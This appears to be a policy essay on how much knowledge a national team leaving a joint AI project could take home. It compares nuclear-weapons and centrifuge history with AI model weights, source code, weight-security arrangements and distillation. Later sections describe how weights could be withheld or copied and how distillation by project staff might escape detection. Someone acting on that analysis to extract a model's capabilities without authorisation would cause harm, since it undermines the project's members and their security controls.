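Even if people lost the skill to build nuclear weapons, they would still know that such weapons work. General Leslie Groves, who directed the wartime project, testified in 1945 that "the big secret" was that the bomb had gone off, as Burr (2003) recounts in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*. MacKenzie and Spinardi agree that people in later programmes learn from earlier ones how hard the task is. A government that knows the work can succeed will keep funding it through years of disappointing results, much as Collins's Glasgow physicists kept adjusting their crystal once they believed the Russian figures. It also knows which approaches worked, so it need not fund several at once, as the Americans did.

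Another concession is that relevant skills survive outside weapons laboratories. Engineers in the nuclear power industry handle some of the same materials and combine theory, experiment and computer models in similar ways. Work on electronics and conventional weapons maintains other relevant skills, and all of these people would still have jobs during a long halt in bomb-making. Ritchie therefore argues that nuclear disarmament would be hardest to reverse if states also restricted or gave up nuclear power, though that would conflict with the right to peaceful nuclear energy in existing treaties.

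MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that there may be an easier way to build a bomb. The well-documented programmes were mostly meant to produce a modern arsenal and employed hundreds of people on design. Someone content with a crude and unreliable weapon might get by with far less. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued this forcefully in the 1970s, and Edward Teller dismissed the idea. Taylor later put his name to a more cautious assessment, which stressed that written procedures rarely go smoothly for people who have never done the work. As far as anyone knows, nobody has tried the easier way, so MacKenzie and Spinardi do not rule it out.

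With these concessions, their thesis is mainly about delay. They compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a machine without stopping it. A state that had to relearn bomb-making and also produce the nuclear material might take long enough for inspectors and intelligence agencies to notice. Delay could also be useful to a joint AI project, because a state that left and needed an extra year to relearn something would be a year further behind.

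### Three physicists and a library

Livermore itself had run what looks like the most direct test of whether documents are enough. In the spring of 1964, it asked physicists who knew nothing about weapons design to produce a credible nuclear weapon from open sources. It called this the Nth Country Experiment because American officials were wondering which country would get the bomb next and how many would follow.

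The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research organisation that publishes declassified records, describes how the experiment worked. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, started it, and Robert Selden joined in March 1965. Pipkorn left the following year. They could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers for calculations. They could communicate with the committee monitoring them only in writing, so that no one's facial expression would reveal that they were close to a right answer.

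Dobson and Selden had a final design after three person-years of work, and it underwent a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They then toured government agencies, presenting their work in the style of a television news programme. James Frank, an experienced Livermore designer, told them only after their last briefing that their bomb would have worked, with an explosion of roughly the same order as the one at Hiroshima.

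This counts against a strong version of the first premise. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees said that a new designer took five years to become useful, yet three beginners had produced a workable design in less than five person-years. Their design was too big to fit on a missile, so they did not need the fine judgment that goes into a modern warhead, but a state that wants its first bomb may not need it either.

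A country with a design still needs materials, facilities and staff to build a weapon. The three physicists assumed that their imaginary country had plutonium, explosives plants, workshops and a place to carry out measurements. According to the National Security Archive, their report includes an estimate of $60 million for the plutonium facilities alone, which would take several hundred people to run. Dennis's list of what a nuclear power needs, which he calls incomplete, includes chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. Los Alamos needed its thousands of staff largely for this kind of work, which the experiment took for granted.

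The three also had help with their experiments. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), they described any test they wanted in writing, and anonymous bomb designers worked out the result and sent it back. They could learn from a test without building the equipment or finding out why the equipment didn't work. The designers could draw on years of real tests, and in the end the students needed another expert to tell them they had succeeded. A country with no such experts would have to rely on its own calculations or set off a bomb to find out whether its design worked.

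Frank also said that the three physicists were in the top quarter of Americans with a physics doctorate, and he did not think that just any three could have done it. He recalled a popular belief after the war that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper, but said that most technical people thought real understanding was much harder to pass on. His view was close to MacKenzie and Spinardi's, although his experiment is the evidence usually cited against them.

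Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor for a new nuclear power was access to plutonium or uranium, not scientific know-how. The experiment supports this for design, but it can't settle the question for manufacturing because nobody manufactured anything. A departing AI team could check its work more easily than Dobson and Selden could. It could train a small model from its remembered plan and see within days whether the plan was badly wrong, although it would learn less about how a very large run might go.

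### Skills that many groups share

Benjamin Sims, who studied the weapons laboratories from inside Los Alamos, reported in 2007 that their knowledge is spread over many groups of specialists, linked by transactional knowledge of how to work together. When circumstances change, the groups and the links between them change too, so the knowledge is more likely to change than to disappear. The interviews make the knowledge sound easier to lose, because in them judgment passes from a senior designer to a junior one and would seem to disappear with the last master.

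The history of American nuclear testing gives some support to both views. The United States stopped testing in 1992 but wanted to be able to resume. Ritchie recounts that a 1993 presidential directive required the Department of Energy to be ready to conduct an underground test within 24 to 36 months of a decision to do so. The laboratories kept staff at the test site, held exercises and maintained a list of retirees they could call back.

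It does not seem to have been enough. In 2016 John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, wrote that the whole process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". A detailed 2021 study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory reached a similar conclusion, because the test teams had dispersed, first-hand knowledge had faded and much of the equipment had fallen into disuse. Geoffrey Steeves, a US Air Force officer, listed fifteen specialties that a test requires, from security to nuclear chemistry. One of them is test integration, the job of making the others work together, which sounds much like transactional knowledge.

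All this happened within 24 years, well short of two generations, in a country that was trying to preserve the knowledge. The people warning of the loss may have wanted more money for test readiness, though, and official plans suggest that the loss was uneven. In 2017 the Department of Energy planned on 6 to 10 months for a simple test with some rules waived, 24 to 36 months for one with full instruments, and 60 months for a test to develop a new capability. If those figures were realistic, the country had kept the skills for a simple test but was losing those needed for more sophisticated ones.

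Ritchie uses a distinction between weak and strong decline that helps to explain this. In weak decline, people stop using a technology but the equipment, skills and organisations remain, so they can start again fairly easily. In strong decline, these have also decayed or disappeared. Nuclear testing was meant to stay in weak decline but drifted towards strong decline.

The United States did preserve its weapons knowledge as a whole, but it took a great deal of money and effort just to keep the weapons much as they were. A programme called stockpile stewardship replaced nuclear tests with computer simulation and new laboratory equipment. Ritchie draws on a 2012 study by Sims and Christopher Henke, who describe the programme as a repair of the whole system, including its institutions and the reasons people gave for having it. The laboratories can still assess warheads, but they use different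 methods, and their younger staff know different things from the people who watched the tests.

Ritchie concludes that once a state had taken its weapons complex apart and let its skills lapse, disarmament would be very hard to reverse, and perhaps impossible in practice. But Ritchie treats irreversibility as a matter of degree and accepts that a state willing to ignore time, difficulty and cost could probably rebuild its weapons. Documents would remain, and some of the people who had used them would still be around for a while.

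### Practice does not stop when a team goes home

Uninvention requires people to stop practising the relevant skills, but a departing AI team will probably continue practising them at home. Its government might even withdraw from the project so that the team can do so. In the example of the five-state project, the twenty researchers could start training smaller models on the computers they have, hire graduates and teach them. Their skills would then spread to people who had never worked in the project. AI companies and universities elsewhere would also preserve similar skills, on a much larger scale than the civilian nuclear industry preserves skills relevant to bomb-making.

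Only the skills that the team couldn't use at home would be likely to fade. With a tenth of the project's computing power, the four pretraining engineers would have no chance to deal with failures that occur only in the project's largest runs. The team of twenty would also have left 980 colleagues behind, so their transactional knowledge would immediately lose much of its use. They would have to work out how to coordinate a much smaller staff, but could draw on what they had seen in the project.

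## National teams and experts who took nuclear know-how home

One case in nuclear history is close to that of the twenty researchers. From late 1943, about twenty scientists from Britain worked at Los Alamos on a joint project. The US Congress ended the collaboration in 1946, and the scientists took what they knew home. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in October 1952.

### Nineteen scientists from Britain

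Britain had joined because it could not keep up alone. In 1940 its bomb research was ahead of the American effort, but by July 1942 the minister in charge, Sir John Anderson, was warning Churchill that this pioneering work was "a dwindling asset". The two countries merged their projects in August 1943. The scale of the American programme staggered the British, as Fakley recounts in *The British Mission*. Its estimated cost had already passed a billion dollars, while Britain spent about half a million pounds that year. James Chadwick, the physicist who led the British scientists in America, decided their first duty was to help the Americans, and Britain suspended almost all its own work on the bomb.

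Fakley names 19 members of the British mission at Los Alamos. *Foreword* (2021), the introduction to a collection of papers on the wartime laboratory, puts the number at two dozen. The counts may differ because Los Alamos National Laboratory includes the Danish physicist Niels Bohr and his son as members, while Fakley treats Bohr as a consultant. Either way, the mission made up less than 1 per cent of the technical staff. About 35 more British scientists worked on uranium enrichment at Berkeley, and others worked on reactors at an Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal.

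The Americans assigned the British to existing groups rather than to a compartment of their own. The British worked at first in nuclear physics and later mostly on the explosive side of the weapon and its assembly. Six of the 19 led joint groups and a seventh led a section. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee from Germany, took over a group in the Theoretical Division when the laboratory could not spare any other senior theorist, according to an assessment quoted in *Who Invented the Trinity Nuclear Test's Christy Gadget?* (2021). But according to Fakley, none of the British worked in the groups that prepared plutonium or studied its chemistry and metallurgy.

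Some of the mission's leaders were already thinking about what Britain would need later. Chadwick (1944), in *Letter From Chadwick to Peierls, about Klaus Fuchs*, asked Peierls to make sure that Los Alamos did not request Fuchs, a theorist then working in New York. Chadwick wanted Fuchs for work in England that he admitted could make no difference to the war. He could not tell the Americans this without causing resentment, so he asked Peierls to arrange it by suggestion. Fuchs went to Los Alamos anyway. A government thinking of leaving a joint AI project could also try to move its people to where they would be most useful to it afterwards, and the other members might not notice.

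President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, on 1 August 1946. It restricted a broad category of information, civilian as well as military, and made passing it on punishable by death, as Brown explains in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before.

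### What the British remembered

The wartime agreement required the British to leave their written records at Los Alamos, but some written material reached Britain anyway. Anthony French, a young physicist who had arrived in October 1944, took his own notes on Enrico Fermi's course in neutron physics. He turned them into a final version in England in 1947, according to *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy* (2008). Former members of the British mission also compiled a working manual for the bomb from memory, hoping it would let Britain duplicate the American weapon without repeating the work of Los Alamos.

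Fuchs was the most useful contributor. He had been passing the laboratory's secrets to the Soviet Union, which gave him a reason to learn them thoroughly, and unlike his colleagues he had taken documents with him. His British employers did not know this until 1950. The British case is therefore not a clean test of how much an honest team can remember.

According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the British veterans could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but they often did not know how to make the parts. Their knowledge of plutonium metallurgy was sketchy, which is unsurprising because the Americans had not let them work in that area. They also had to repeat experiments because they had left the detailed numerical results behind. But practical problems came up even in areas where the British felt confident, so the American restrictions explain only some of the gaps. Even without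 those restrictions, nineteen people could not have observed everything that 3,000 were doing.

The know-how from Montreal transferred to Britain more successfully. British staff there had designed a research reactor, which was running in England by July 1948. The Montreal laboratory had also developed a way of separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, and had tried it on 20 milligrams. Britain built a full-scale plant around this process and finished it on schedule in April 1951. The plant ran for twelve years and exceeded its production targets. The first plutonium metal, cast in March 1952, was too impure for a bomb. Still, the returning staff were bringing home a process that their own laboratory had developed, and they had several years to scale it up.

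The British had seen Los Alamos grow, but they still underestimated how many people they would need. A plan drawn up in November 1944 allowed for fewer than 400 people in a whole atomic research establishment, including reactors. William Penney, a mathematician who had worked at Los Alamos and went on to lead the design of the British bomb, first asked for 220 staff, but by mid-1948 he needed nearly 500. At the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, excluding industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons.

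The British also intended to copy the American bomb exactly, since they knew it worked. But they changed the design twice, in 1950 and 1951, mainly because they thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete weapon on board. Each change took them further from what the veterans remembered and required new calculations.

### Waiting for plutonium

The British took five years and nine months to get from the government's decision to build a bomb, in January 1947, to the test on 3 October 1952. That was longer than the Manhattan Project, but they were setting up plutonium production at the same time as they designed the bomb. Work on the reactors that would make the plutonium began in September 1947. The first started up in October 1950 and the second in June 1951. Both produced less than planned because of faulty calculations, and Penney got enough plutonium only through extraordinary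 measures, by 1 August 1952, nine weeks before the test.

Even with a perfect manual, therefore, Britain could hardly have tested a bomb much before the summer of 1952. But Penney's team was also still solving serious design problems in the final months, and only trials that summer reassured it that imperfections in some of the parts would not matter. If Britain had been given plutonium in 1950, the design would probably have delayed the test instead. Nobody can say for how long, because the availability of plutonium had helped set the team's deadline, and the team might have worked faster with an earlier one.

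The Soviet Union had no scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but it had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Fuchs. In the second half of 1945, Soviet intelligence gave the description to Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, and a few trusted colleagues. They were already working on a design of their own but decided that a copy would be safer. They tested the copy in August 1949, about four years after receiving the description.

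As Dennis points out, Britain and the Soviet Union drew on the same source, but Britain had him in person and the Soviet Union had only his documents. The Soviet Union still finished faster. This does not show that tacit knowledge was unimportant, because the two countries' speed also depended on industry and government support. The Soviet Union spent the four years creating an entire nuclear industry, and its first reactor for making plutonium did not start up until June 1948. Stalin gave the work enormous priority, whereas in Britain other government bodies resisted releasing skilled staff.

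Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his scientists had to redo all the calculations and experiments. They had some reason to repeat the work even if they understood every line, since a spy's report could contain mistakes or be a deception. Khariton also had reason to play down the help, because the bomb was his team's great achievement. But the staffing figures partly support him. He had asked for 70 people, an official wondered why he needed so many, and he eventually used many times that number. The engineering caused more trouble than the physics, and in 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy.

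The bomb-makers had to wait for plutonium, but a departing AI team can start work without a similar wait if its state already owns enough chips. If the state has to buy them or build a data centre, its engineers can use the delay to rewrite software and repeat small experiments, much as Penney's team used its own delay. Gaps in what the engineers remember then set the project back only if filling them takes longer than getting the hardware.

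### The French chemists, and the Soviet advisers in China

French scientists brought home knowledge of a different part of the wartime project. Several of them, including the chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt, had worked on reactors and plutonium separation at the Montreal laboratory, but none had designed weapons. Goldschmidt went home in 1946 to the new French atomic energy commission. In late 1949 his team isolated a tiny quantity of plutonium, the first in France, from fuel used in a French reactor.

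France did not test a bomb until February 1960, and the delay was mostly political. Many French people opposed a weapons programme, and others thought that only a superpower could manage one, until the British test suggested otherwise. The government committed itself in 1954 and opened two weapons research centres in 1955. By 1957 the project employed more than 750 people, not counting those producing plutonium, and that number tripled in the next two years. MacKenzie and Spinardi found no sign that the French tried to copy an earlier weapon.

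France took five to six years to go from commitment to test, about as long as Britain, with no veterans of weapons design. The nineteen people from Los Alamos may still have saved Britain significant time, because France started with advantages. It already had people who could extract plutonium in 1954, and it could draw on another decade of published physics. Britain in 1947 had to build up both plutonium production and weapons design in a country short of coal, money and engineers.

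China had to continue its bomb programme after its foreign experts went home. The Soviet Union had agreed in 1957 to supply a prototype bomb, but it broke the promise and in 1960 withdrew its technical advisers. It had trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers and supplied a reactor, but Chinese colleagues remembered its weapon designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". Two of the designers left behind shredded papers, which the Chinese pieced together and found useful. China tested its first bomb in 1964, four years after the advisers left. The bomb used uranium, whereas the Soviet Union, Britain and France had all begun with plutonium, so the Soviet designers' secrecy does not seem to have prevented the Chinese from finding their own route.

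National teams like the British one are unusual, but Carrigan found that almost every successful nuclear state had scientists who trained abroad and came home. South Africa sent five future heads of laboratories to Argonne, an American national laboratory, where they trained mostly in peaceful uses of nuclear technology. One of them later led South Africa's Atomic Energy Board. After the Cold War, the United States paid Russian weapons scientists to stay where they were because it feared they would sell their skills abroad. The exodus never happened, but by 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites. Governments were watching for experts who might leave and gave less attention to foreign students who would take their training home.

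### A centrifuge from memory

Uranium is another route to a bomb. Since the 1970s, the usual way to enrich it has been the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that separates one form of uranium from another. One of the clearest cases of a person carrying a technology across a border in his head involved the centrifuge.

The Soviet Union captured Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist, in the war and put him to work on centrifuges. He and his colleagues needed years of experiments to build a simple, reliable machine. The Soviets released him in 1956 without letting him take notes or reports. At a meeting in Amsterdam in 1957, he was astonished by how far the West lagged behind. "I had it in my head", he told the New York Times, whose profile of him is available from The Electricity Forum as *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*. The US Atomic Energy Commission recruited him in 1958, and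 by 1960 he had recreated the Soviet machine in a small laboratory at the University of Virginia.

The choice of university mattered because Jesse Beams, who had led the American centrifuge work during the war, was still there. Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, summarises research by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear security specialist, on why Beams had not succeeded. The Manhattan Project had put each enrichment method under a single scientific leader. When Beams could not make his machine reliable, the project declared the whole approach a dead end in 1944. According to Kemp, the engineering solutions that Zippe's group applied had mostly existed since around 1900. Zippe could therefore show the Virginia researchers that the abandoned method worked, and they knew enough about centrifuges to understand him.

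Wellerstein calls the improvements clever but hardly revolutionary. But Houston Wood, a centrifuge expert at the same university, recalls in History News Network's *Who Invented the Centrifuge?* that "problems of great difficulty had to be solved". Both can be right, because a solution may be explained in an afternoon even if it took years to find. A departing AI researcher who knows which of a hundred plausible training methods worked is in a position similar to Zippe's, at least if her new colleagues are as well prepared as the Virginians were.

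Zippe's knowledge did not stay tacit for long. He wrote progress reports with diagrams and photographs, which the government apparently left unclassified. It tried to restrict the technology in 1960, but by then scientists in Europe were free to pursue it. The Atomic Energy Commission then paid Union Carbide to find out how easily others could develop it too. A team of no more than 15 people mastered the machine within 15 months, according to an account by Kemp that the National Security Archive cites. According to the archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), Union Carbide concluded that a small secret centrifuge plant would in general not be too difficult to build. However, the company's engineers could start from a Soviet design that Zippe had already reconstructed, and they had the support of an American industrial firm.

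### Khan's documents and his customers

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, learned about centrifuges inside a multinational enterprise. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together, and their industrial partners founded a joint company, Urenco, the following year. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor, not for Urenco itself. After joining in 1972, he translated technical documents and was able to visit an enrichment plant. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copied drawings and the names of the companies that supplied the parts.

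The supplier list may have helped Pakistan as much as the drawings did, because Pakistan could not make many of the components and the list named suppliers that could. Khan had also seen working centrifuges, although unlike Zippe he had not spent years building them. Pakistan first enriched uranium in 1978, a little over two years after he came home, but needed several more years to make enough for a weapon.

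Pakistan also reportedly received a complete bomb design and some enriched uranium from China. Dennis thinks the gift did little to speed up Pakistan's programme. According to American officials, the Pakistanis needed several years to master one essential part of the weapon, even with a proven design.

Khan later sold centrifuge technology to other countries, and apparently promised Libya everything it would need to make nuclear weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it. He points out that Libya had already bought advanced Western weapons that its own forces could not operate, and says it would have depended on its supplier for every skill. Libya gave up the programme without building a bomb. Pakistan had received much of the same technology from Khan, but it had scientists and engineers who could use it.

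### Could most states have managed without help?

Kemp (2014) argues roughly, in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, that centrifuges are simple enough that it hardly matters who took knowledge of them home. He holds that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign assistance or materials that export controls could block. His evidence is the history of some twenty national programmes, along with once-secret American and British studies of how easily other countries could build the machine. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, he also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. In his view, ordinary manufacturing caught up with the technology in the 1970s and 1980s, so governments should address states' reasons for wanting the bomb instead of relying on control of the technology.

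In *Preventing Illegal Exports*, Albright (2001) draws almost the opposite conclusion from the record, saying that few of the states seeking nuclear weapons have managed without important equipment, materials and technology from abroad. He and Kemp are partly answering different questions. A country in a hurry will buy a component it could have learned to make, so a purchase does not prove that the country needed foreign help. Kemp's sample also includes countries such as Sweden and Italy, which developed centrifuges but never built weapons. They had strong engineering industries, so their success is weaker evidence of what a poorer country could do under sanctions.

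Iraq offers some support for Albright. It began its centrifuge programme in 1987 with an old, openly published design by Beams. *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, from exportcontrols.info, recounts that by early 1988 Iraq was having numerous problems making parts and running test machines, and turned to a German company for help. Iran also had plenty of written information, yet a significant number of its early centrifuges destroyed themselves. Carrigan reports that the engineers eventually traced the fault to how technicians handled the parts during assembly, which an experienced colleague could have told them in a sentence. Finding it themselves probably delayed them by a matter of weeks. This is a fair example of tacit knowledge, but it is a small barrier if a competent team gets past it so quickly.

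Kemp accepts that running a research and development programme is still hard. He cites Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries whose own politics, bureaucracy and culture held them back. This brings him closer to his opponents than his conclusion suggests, because the ability to organise specialists, recognise failure and keep a project going is largely tacit, and a country cannot buy it from smugglers. A team that has worked inside a well-run joint AI project could take some of this ability home when it leaves.

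### The cases side by side

| Case | What they had been able to see | What they took | What the recipient still had to do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British mission, home by 1946–47 | Much of Los Alamos, except work on plutonium chemistry and metallurgy | Memory, some notes, Fuchs's documents | Produce plutonium, repeat experiments, learn to make the parts | 5 years 9 months from decision to test |
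| French scientists, home from 1946 | Reactors and plutonium separation, no weapons design | Mainly plutonium chemistry and reactor experience | Design a weapon, build the plants | About 3 years to first plutonium; 5 to 6 years from the 1954 commitment to test |
| Fuchs's documents, in Soviet hands by 1945 | Fuchs knew the design well; no Soviet scientist had seen the work | A detailed description, no team | Build a nuclear industry, repeat the experiments | About 4 years to test |
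| Zippe, in the United States from 1958 | The whole Soviet machine, which he had helped to develop | Memory only | Rebuild one machine in an experienced laboratory | About 2 years |
| Khan, home at the end of 1975 | Technical documents and an enrichment plant | Drawings and supplier contacts | Buy or make the parts, build a plant | Over 2 years to first enriched uranium |

The times in the last column do not measure the value of what people carried, because the goals and starting points differed. Zippe had to make a machine work in a laboratory, while Khan needed a plant and the British needed a weapon. France tested a bomb about 14 years after Goldschmidt's return, but for much of that time its government had not asked for one.

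The national programmes differed enormously in money and political priority. Britain spent £44 million on nuclear weapons facilities between 1946 and early 1953, when it was heavily in debt. China's programme involved several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants with basic training in finding and refining uranium. Britain got its uranium under a wartime agreement with the Americans, and the supply continued after the McMahon Act had stopped the exchange of weapons information. Some information still reached Britain after that. An American reactor specialist visited in 1948 with information that made the British change the layout of their reactors.

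Existing skill is the hardest of these influences to separate from the know-how people brought home. Zippe joined a laboratory that had nearly two decades of centrifuge experience, and the Soviet Union was already strong in nuclear physics when Fuchs's papers arrived. In a joint AI project, member states with strong laboratories and plenty of chips at home are therefore likely to be the most able to use what their people bring back, and they could also leave the project most easily.

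## Model weights and source code

The people who received Fuchs's description of the bomb or Khan's centrifuge drawings still had to build the bomb or the centrifuges. A file of model weights is a finished product that anyone with a copy, some chips and a standard program for running models can use the same day. The weights are also entirely explicit knowledge. No one has ever known the numbers in the file, so no one on the project can take them home from memory.

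### How much a person can remember

A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. In 1986 Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, estimated that people hold about 10⁹ bits in long-term memory. The weights take up about 16,000 times as many bits.

Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains how Landauer arrived at his figure. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, short passages of music and nonsense syllables, and were tested minutes or days later on how much they remembered. The tests often used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, which even a vague memory would help to answer. Many experiments also tested people who had never seen the material, which let Landauer subtract lucky guesses. He divided the amount remembered by the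 study time and got about two bits per second, whatever the material. Over a lifetime, that adds up to somewhat more than 10⁹ bits.

The estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten, and it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. It also doesn't measure how much a brain could hold, as Landauer stressed in the title of a follow-up, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). Other researchers had estimated that the brain has 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ connections between cells and assumed that each could store a few bits. If they were right, a brain would have room for the weights, but a person would still need about 250,000 years to learn them at two bits per second.

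Dictating the weights would also take a person about 50,000 years at around 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that people process information at about that rate in tasks as different as typing and remembering. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that other scientists dispute the figure, but their objection concerns the unconscious control of movement, which would not help someone recite numbers faster.

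Dividing the memorization among several people would not help much. The twenty researchers who leave the five-state project could together remember about 1/800 of the file. All 1,000 staff could remember a sixteenth of it if they remembered nothing else, which would not be enough to run the model. Engineers can often round the weights to half a byte each and keep the model usable, but the smaller file is still 4,000 times Landauer's figure.

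Source code is far smaller. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention training pipelines with tens of thousands of lines of code. At 40 one-byte characters per line, a 50,000-line pipeline would take up 2 megabytes, a millionth of the size of the weights. That is only slightly more than the information an average adult has learned about the English language. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) puts that amount at 12.5 million bits, most of it the meanings of words.

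| | Size in bits | Compared with Landauer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights at two bytes each | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 16,000 times larger |
| The same weights at half a byte each | 4 × 10¹² | 4,000 times larger |
| A training pipeline of 50,000 lines | 1.6 × 10⁷ | About 60 times smaller |
| An adult's knowledge of English | 1.25 × 10⁷ | 80 times smaller |

On these figures, an engineer's memory could hold the code. At Landauer's rate she could learn it in about 280 eight-hour days, though her colleagues would have rewritten a good part of it by then. The need to get every character right keeps people from memorizing code. Landauer's tests gave people credit for vague memories, but a single wrong character can stop a program from running.

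### What a copy of the weights is good for

If the departing state had a copy of the weights, it could run the model at once. Many AI chips have about 100 gigabytes of memory or more, so twenty would hold all 2 terabytes, and the state would need some more chips to answer users. It could also fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new data), for instance to make it better at the national language. The state could do both without knowing how the project made the model.

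Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast this immediate capability with the "generative advantage" of an algorithmic insight, which its holder can apply to one model after another. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method that uses people's judgments of a model's answers. Someone who had obtained the method before its inventors published it would not have had a model to run, but could have made every language model they later trained much more useful, if they had the computing power, data and engineers to train one. A state without those resources would get more from the weights.

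Having a model's weights is not enough to know how to build the next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them. An engineer can at least see the number and size of the model's layers, but not which web pages the data group discarded or how many training runs failed before one succeeded.

A copy of the weights also falls behind quickly. It will work as well in ten years as it does today, but few people may want it by then. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for a given level of performance about threefold each year, while developers have increased the computing power of frontier training runs about fivefold. Together, these increase the frontier's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) about 15-fold each year. A state that left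 with the weights and could not improve them would be about 15 times behind after one year and 225 times behind after two.

### Keeping the file in one place

A project can keep its weights on a few servers because hardly anyone needs to handle them. Researchers can send the model questions and study the answers, or start a training job that updates the weights on those servers. The data group can do its work without a copy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an earlier RAND report on protecting weights that rules out keeping them on laptops from the second of its five security levels upwards.

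Central storage gives a great deal of power to whichever state has the servers. When the wartime nuclear collaboration ended, the written records were at Los Alamos, and the Americans kept them. If one member of the five-state project hosts all the weights, it can cut the other four off from a model they helped pay for, and it could leave the project and keep the weights.

The others may therefore want copies of their own. But if every member hosts a copy, a state that withdraws already has the weights on its own territory. The remaining members can ask it to delete them, but they would find it very hard to check that no other copy exists.

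Encryption would help to some extent. The project could encrypt every copy and divide the key among the members, so that a site could load the model only if, say, three of the five agreed. A state that left would then have a file it could not read. But chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, so encryption protects a stored copy better than one in use. The members would also need to trust the hardware at each site, which the host state physically controls.

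A cheaper compromise would be to store the weights in two member states and let the other three use the model over a network. Only two states, instead of five, could then withdraw with the file, and neither host alone could cut everyone off. However, the other three could still use the model's answers to train their own models.

### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer gives a strong model (the teacher) many questions or tasks, collects its answers, and trains a weaker model (the student) to produce similar ones. The loss can be the same as in pretraining, −log p for each token, where p is now the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote.

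Someone with the teacher's weights can get more out of each answer, because they can see the probability q that the teacher gave to every possible next token. The loss at each position in the text is then −Σ q log p, where p is the student's probability for a token and the sum is over all possible tokens. This trains the student on the probabilities of the alternatives as well as on the token that was chosen. A state that holds the weights is therefore better placed to distill the model than one that sees only its text.

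AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list distillation from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, among the techniques behind V3 and R1, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These models drew wide attention in early 2025 because they competed with leading American models on several benchmarks despite using about a tenth of the computing power in training. DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, but analysts estimated its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. DeepSeek already had a large research operation to make use of whatever it gained from distillation.

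The most detailed accusation of distillation without permission is *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, the laboratories mainly targeted Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and reasoning through multi-step tasks. DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers, which produces the scores that reinforcement learning needs, Anthropic said. It also reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

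Anthropic says it has high confidence in these attributions, which rest largely on technical records from its own systems. It also has a commercial and political interest in them. In the same post, it argued for American restrictions on chip exports and said that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depended in significant part on what they had extracted from American models. The number of exchanges cannot establish that, because it does not measure how much the student models improved. It is also unclear when distillation becomes misconduct. Anthropic itself calls it a widely used and legitimate method, and Fortune (2026) touched on the problem of telling where standard industry practice starts.

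A rough calculation suggests that distillation can transfer useful abilities with much less data than the model's weights take up. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would come to 16 billion tokens, or about 64 gigabytes of text, which is about 3 per cent of the size of a 2-terabyte weights file. But developers pretrain on trillions of tokens, and 16 billion is less than 1 per cent of even 2 trillion. A distiller therefore still needs a capable model to start from, which it can then improve at particular tasks.

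Distillation would be harder to detect in a joint AI project than it was for Anthropic. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of similar requests that all target a narrow ability. The project's post-training group would send requests like that every working day to grade answers and invent training tasks. Researchers from any member state could therefore collect many of the model's answers without doing anything unusual, and could train a model on them if they took them home.

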